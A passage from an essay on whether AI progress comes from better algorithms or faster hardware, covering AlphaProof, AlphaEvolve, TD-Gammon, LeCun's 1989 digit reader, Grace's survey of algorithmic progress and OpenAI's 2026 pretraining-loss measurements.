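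With David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, he had already made the positive case. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted agents that learn "predominantly from experience". They thought that in mathematics, coding and science, what a system could get from human data was close to its limit, according to Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*

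Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly because people got locked into the human-knowledge approach. He added that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, on which Silver also worked, is evidence against him. Its network learned first from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in proofs written by people, and only then from its own attempts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the human material as an essential foundation. Performance kept rising throughout the practice that followed.

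### Search with a learned guide

AlphaProof belongs to a group of systems that search much as early AI programs did, but with a neural network choosing what to try:

| System | What it searches | What guides it | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist (1956) | Steps in a proof | Hand-written rules | The program's rules of logic |
| Reasoning models (from 2024) | Lines of reasoning in ordinary language | The model's training | Often only the model itself |
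| AlphaProof (2024) | Steps in a formal proof | A network that suggests steps and estimates difficulty | The proof checker Lean |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Computer programs | A language model that rewrites the best ones | A scoring program from the user |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out a long chain of thought before answering. They often abandon one approach and start another, which is a kind of backtracking, though the basic method stores no tree of alternatives. In training, reinforcement learning rewards chains that end in a correct answer. Hubert and colleagues report that results improve with the logarithm of computing, both in training and in use, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last, as in chess. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Georgiev,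 Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, so Hubert and colleagues were out of date in thinking it still beyond the reach of language models.

### AlphaProof and the Logic Theorist

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Like the Logic Theorist, it starts from the goal and looks for a step that leaves something easier to prove. One successful step is enough to prove a goal, but if that step splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof must prove every part. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many remain on the longest unfinished branch. The search spends most of its time where the estimates look best. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the design back through several earlier systems that paired a learned guide with a tree search.

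A language model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Some translations were inaccurate, but that didn't matter much because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving any of the statements. The practice took the equivalent of about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's specialised chips, a scale that Hubert and colleagues concede is probably beyond most academic groups.

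| Computing per problem, on one chip | Past Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 53.9% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 58.3% |

Going from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added only 10.5 percentage points, so the combinatorial explosion hasn't gone away. Training the network that guides the search made a much bigger difference. After training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of these problems with only 300 simulations each, where a simulation is one pass down the search tree. O'Rorke's version of the Logic Theorist was allowed 200 subproblems on far easier theorems. AlphaProof is close to Newell and Simon's idea of intelligence, a system that searches little because it chooses well. But its choices come from a network with 3 billion weights. At two operations per weight, the first PDP-10 would have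 taken about four hours to produce a single token of one suggestion, if the network had fitted in its memory.

The extra training in the last two rows also has a precedent in the advice of Pólya, who influenced the Logic Theorist and told students who were stuck to try an easier related problem. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates simpler and more general versions of it and practises on those. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of this practice on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. A year later another system, *Aristotle* (2025), reached gold-medal level with a similar search in Lean, helped by lemmas that a language model had first worked out informally.

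AlphaProof replaced the hand-written heuristics of early AI but still relied on hand-written knowledge in Mathlib, a library of formal definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote over years. Human experts also translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean. The geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib lacked what Olympiad geometry needed. People typed in Mathlib's facts, as they did Cyc's, but mathematics has exact definitions and a program can check every entry.

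### AlphaEvolve and Eurisko

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for programs. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far, a scoring program runs the new versions, and the better ones go into the next round. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search heuristic with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In 100 seconds, one core of the 2026 laptop runs a trillion instructions, which would have taken the first PDP-10 about a month.

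Georgiev and colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. DeepMind's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. For one easy problem, running the language model cost only a few dollars.

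Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover new heuristics in much the way AlphaEvolve discovers programs, but he had to find a special way of writing them before small edits made sense. AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so more of its edits make sense. Both systems still depend on a reliable score. Eurisko did best in a war game with a clear winner, and AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly.

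People still have to decide how solutions are scored. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but they were experts choosing problems with clear numerical goals. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts, so it's hard to tell how much searching the systems did. A model that had learned from existing mathematics guided the search, and in several cases a proof checker verified the result. Mathematicians had posed most of the questions. Hubert and colleagues regard teaching a program which questions are interesting as an unsolved problem. Wang met the same problem in 1958, when he couldn't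 define a trivial theorem.

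## Could the better ideas have been found without the faster computers?

A 386 could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level in 1989, by Hippke's measurements, and a program like Wang's would probably have fitted on the JOHNNIAC. Both machines could have done far more with better software, but that doesn't mean their users could have found it. Wang took his main idea from logicians who had worked it out on paper in the 1930s, but Stockfish's developers test their ideas by playing thousands of games on computers far faster than a 386.

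### What it costs to test an idea

Moravec complained in 1976 that slow computers hold up experiments, and chess allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a programmer changes one rule and plays the new version against the old, with a fifth of the games drawn. To be fairly sure that the change helped, the programmer needs a lead of about two standard errors. Detecting a gain of 100 rating points takes about 40 games, or a week at four hours a game. A gain of 10 points takes about 4,000 games, and a gain of 5 points takes about 16,000, or more than seven years. Faster games would shorten the test, but the program would search less deeply in them.

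Researchers could therefore find big ideas on slow computers, such as Slate and Atkin's switch to full-width search, but not the small ones that make up most of Stockfish.

Some ideas can be worked out without playing any games, as when Moore and Knuth proved on paper how much work alpha–beta saves at any depth. Other ideas look promising on paper but have to be run on a computer to show whether they work. Brügmann thought of growing a search tree from random Go games, but his computers were too slow to try it.

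### The hardware lottery

Neural networks are the best-known case of an idea that became practical only when suitable machines existed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the hardware and software available at the time, rather than because it is better than its rivals. By the 1980s, several people had worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with more than one layer. But training takes enormous numbers of identical multiplications, and ordinary processors did them more or less one at a time.

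Graphics chips, developed for video games, do thousands of calculations at once. Hooker compares two experiments on recognising cats in pictures. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet, an image-recognition network that ran on graphics chips in 2012, as the tipping point for the whole approach.

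By the same reasoning, heuristic search was luckier than learning networks in the 1960s because it suited the computers available. It consists mostly of comparisons, jumps and list operations, which a PDP-10 handled well, and depth-first search needs very little memory. Learning networks, which Samuel had set aside in 1959, needed far more computing.

Hooker argues that hardware lotteries delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. This is plausible for neural networks, since we know they later succeeded. It's much harder to use as a general explanation, because supporters of any failed method can blame the hardware. Supporters of the General Problem Solver could have blamed slow computers, although more speed would barely have helped it.

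*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available. One way to do this is to run a slow computer for a long time, as McCarthy told Moravec to do with a single picture. That can confirm an idea that already works, but it's a poor way to test many versions of an idea to find one that works.

### Ideas that lose on small computers

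A small experiment can also make a useful method look useless. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) measures improvements to language models by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computing the new method needs to match the old one. It divides the improvements into two groups. Compute-independent advances give roughly the same gain on small and large training runs. Compute-dependent advances do little on small runs, or even make things worse, but help on large ones.

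From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and classed it as compute-dependent. They put two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, at about 1.7 times each. They then trained two small networks themselves, with these results:

| Change | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
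|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word looks back at only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the network share stored data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. Anyone who tried sparse attention only on the smaller network would probably have dropped it. But neither attention method got above 1 at either size, so the experiment shows only that the harm shrinks as the network grows. Evidence of a benefit at large scale has to come from other studies. The supposedly compute-independent changes also lost part of their gain on the larger network.

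One group estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later removed the well-known small improvements from a small Transformer and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total at small scale was less than a hundredfold gain.

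They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with computing. The first was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

The second change was in how to use more computing power. In 2020 a team under Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of it into a bigger network. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that the network and the training text should grow together. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but Chinchilla's is more efficient at larger sizes, so the mistake was barely detectable until larger training runs were possible. Correcting it made training 3.7 times as efficient at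 the amounts of computing used in 2023. Measured in doublings, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

The factor of 352 was extrapolated a long way, from networks with at most 29 million weights to training runs of about 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the slope could change it substantially, and that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. They found the Transformer ahead at every size they tried, but Sanderson and colleagues cite speech research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

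A patient researcher might have noticed the Transformer's promise in 1996, but the results would probably not have impressed anyone. The smaller of the two original models took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train, which is about a thousand years on a 100 MIPS workstation. A run of 10^15 operations would have taken four months. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of about eight over LSTMs from all the methods they tested, but the resulting model's predictions would have been about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

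Some ideas work better with more computing, which also makes it hard to divide credit between ideas and computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient with 100,000 times the computing. If a company finds the method first and buys the computers later, the idea gets credit for the factor of four. Chess has the same problem, because much of modern software's advantage appears only on fast machines. Alpha–beta's saving also grows with search depth, but it is already a factor of 18 at two plies, so nobody needed a fast computer to see that it worked.

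### Backgammon on a workstation

TD-Gammon is the best counterexample from the period, because its author both trained it and ran it on a computer of the time. Gerald Tesauro wrote it at IBM in the early 1990s. Backgammon is a terrible game for deep search. There are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so the branching factor is around 400. TD-Gammon looked only a ply or two ahead and relied on a small neural network to score the positions. The network took in 198 numbers describing the board, passed them through 40 to 80 hidden units, and estimated each side's chances of winning. It learned by playing both sides:

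1. The program plays the move that leads to the best estimate for the side to move.
2. It compares the new estimate with the one before. If the chance of winning has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, it adjusts the weights so that the earlier position, and to a lesser extent the positions before that, would score higher.
3. When the game ends, it uses the actual result in place of an estimate.

Tesauro's method is close to what Samuel did for checkers in 1959. Tesauro replaced Samuel's weighted sum with a network that could form its own features, and the result of each game corrected its estimates.

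After 300,000 games, a version given only the rules and the raw board played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, including Tesauro's Neurogammon, which had learned from an expert's choices. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and had the program play 1.5 million games on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. That version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

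In 1976, Stanford's KL-10 could have played the first 300,000 games in 24 days, assuming one instruction per operation, which is optimistic. A game has roughly 55 moves, and scoring 20 options for each move with the smaller network takes about 18 million operations per game, or about 5 × 10^12 for all 300,000. A researcher who had the machine to himself for four hours a night, as Moravec sometimes did, would have needed five months. The 1.5-million-game version would have needed eight months of continuous running.

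So a 1970s mainframe could just about have trained a decent backgammon player, but two ideas were missing. Backpropagation wasn't widely known until 1986, and Sutton didn't publish the general theory of learning from successive estimates until 1988. This is good evidence for McCarthy's side, although it covers only one successful run and not the failures that would have come before it.

Backgammon may also have suited the method unusually well. The dice push the program into varied positions, so it doesn't keep playing the same game against itself. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair later got a respectable player from simple hill climbing, without Tesauro's learning rule. Similar learning worked less well in chess, where Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess lost most of its games to GNU Chess, a free program, in the mid-1990s.

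### The 1989 digit reader

In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a network of about 1,000 units to read handwritten digits from postcodes. Training on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels took three days on a Sun workstation. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network from its published description and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

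He then trained the same network on the same pictures using methods developed over the intervening 33 years. These included a better rule for adjusting the weights, shifting the pictures by a pixel to add variety, and randomly switching off some units during training. Separately, he tried training on about seven times as many pictures.

| Version | Training pictures | Errors on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
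| 1989 network, rebuilt | 7,291 | 4.1% |
| With modern training methods | 7,291 | 1.6% |
| 1989 methods, more pictures | about 50,000 | about 3% |
| Modern methods, more pictures | about 50,000 | about 1.3% |

Modern methods cut the errors by 60% without slowing the finished network. More data alone cut them by about a quarter. On this small problem, the ideas helped much more than the data, and LeCun's group could have used those ideas. Training with the improved methods takes about three and a half times as many passes through the pictures, which would have taken the Sun workstation about ten days.

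Finding the recipe would have been much harder. A hundred trial runs take Karpathy's laptop two and a half hours, but they would have taken the Sun 300 days. Researchers discovered most of these methods on larger problems with faster machines, and the methods turned out to help the small network as well. Karpathy's broader point was about scale. By 2022, data sets and networks at the frontier were about 100 million times larger than LeCun's.

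### Running a network and training one

A hobby project called ATTN-11 trains a Transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The network has about 1,200 weights and learns to reverse short strings of digits. The first version would have needed several hours to train. After its programmer tuned the learning rates and rewrote the code in assembly language, training took a few minutes. The task is trivial, but the full method, including backpropagation, runs on the old hardware.

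In late 2024 EXO Labs ran a language model with 260,000 weights on a Pentium II computer from the late 1990s. The model wrote simple children's stories at about 39 tokens a second. But training on a token takes around three times as much computation as producing one, so at that speed the Pentium would have needed about two and a half years to learn from a billion tokens.

The training stories are a bigger obstacle. Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write them in vocabulary that a small child would know. Nobody in 1998 had a machine that could write millions of such stories on request, so a demonstration that looks like a pure hardware overhang depends on some of the largest training runs of the 2020s.

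Better data has mattered a great deal in modern language models too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. This gives some support to the old view that programs lacked knowledge, although here the knowledge came from collecting and filtering text better.

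### Grace's six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is the broadest survey comparing gains from better algorithms with gains from faster hardware. It covers satisfiability solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, integer programming, and some kinds of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps that added up to a fairly smooth curve.

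Later measurements in two of these fields show a larger contribution from algorithms. For integer programming, Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold gain from software and a 20-fold gain from hardware. Counted in doublings, the software gain is about 130% of the hardware gain. Hippke's figures for chess give 100% to more than 200%. AI Impacts, which keeps a summary of the earlier findings, notes that nobody has updated them since 2013 and that machine learning has since sped up.

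It's odd that such different fields have such similar ratios, a coincidence Hanson pointed out at the time. If algorithms came from sudden insights, some fields would improve much faster than their hardware and others would stall for decades. One explanation is that faster hardware also drives algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers run more experiments and makes impractical methods practical. Grace's data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since hardware was improving at a similar rate for every field.

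### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a previously private measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict text, and that companies should compare how well their models do it.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average of this loss over every token in a test text. A lower number means better prediction.

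According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 when predicting OpenAI's own code, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss scores. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times faster, by 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, ten times as much computing removed only about a fifth of the loss that training could still remove, so each further tenfold increase reduced loss by less than the one before.

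More computing at the usual rate therefore can't easily explain the acceleration, but that doesn't mean new ideas do. OpenAI plotted the scores against dates. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training computation, which is needed to separate the two causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely.

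An anonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In early 2026 the company fixed the problem, applied all the accumulated improvements at once, and then quickly scaled up on computers it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it's true.

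If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers found two years' worth of better methods without larger training runs, which counts against the idea that progress in algorithms needs ever-larger machines. But they still had far more computing power for experiments than any university, and the accumulated improvements showed up in the loss only when a large run used them.

Work at a smaller company gives firmer evidence that ideas can substitute for hardware. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The run used around half as much computing as GPT-3 did in 2020 and cost about $500,000, not counting the experiments that produced the training method. This is in effect a time-leap comparison for language models, and it implies a large hardware overhang in 2020.

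Loss also doesn't measure all of the progress. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection to relying on loss alone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also shows Anthropic's own loss falling over time.

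Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Companies could then find new methods faster by buying more computers.
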